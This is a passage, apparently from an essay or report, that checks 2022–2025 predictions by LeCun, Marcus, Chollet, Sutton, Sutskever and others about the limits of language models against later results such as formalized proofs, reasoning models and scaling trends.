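| Yann LeCun, 2022: no model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | Wrong within about a year | Pretraining on text, with post-training |
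| Gary Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Looks wrong | RL and agents, on better base models |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will still be unable to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen | Still standing | |
| Chollet, 2024: scaling up language models alone won't solve ARC puzzles | Right | New methods |

nostalgebraist's essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, expected bigger models to produce text that merely sounded like abstract reasoning, and thought little would come of it. The mathematical results refute that. The essay also allowed that such models might become parts of an AGI, which events have not contradicted.

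Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". His prediction about formalizing arbitrary proofs now looks weak, since the Riemann proof builds on decades of number theory, and the results it used had to be expressed in Lean. The prediction could still hold as worded if a few proofs resist formalization, because "arbitrary" is a high standard. His argument that models would remain unreliable in ways that surprise their users has held up better, and Humanity's First Exam supports it.

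LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that models need to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video and interaction. The table example failed because people write down enough about tables for a model to learn the answer from text. The weak results on vision suggest that the wider argument has some force. LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that n tokens stay on course is

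(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of introducing an error, only 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would be correct. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from an error. Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes, and METR's measurements show them completing tasks that take people more than a day. The calculation is right about uncorrected errors, but it doesn't set a limit on what these systems can do.

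In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself called language models a dead end because they imitate what people write and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson, with general methods and computation winning again. Developers have since moved partway toward his position by using RL, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. But the model generally stops learning when the developer releases it, so Sutton's prediction remains open.

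Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel two months later that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform them. The following year partly supported his view, since Kaplan said that better methods had been the main source of progress. But pretraining loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, so pretraining had more room to improve than talk of a new age might suggest. Sutskever's claim about generalisation is harder to judge, because doing so requires comparing how much experience people and models each need to learn the same thing.

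Most researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some might answer differently now, after the results of 2026. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous, because reasoning models already existed at the time. The ARC results support the doubts of respondents who took it to mean larger pretraining runs, but they are much weaker evidence about scaling up pretraining, RL and longer reasoning together.
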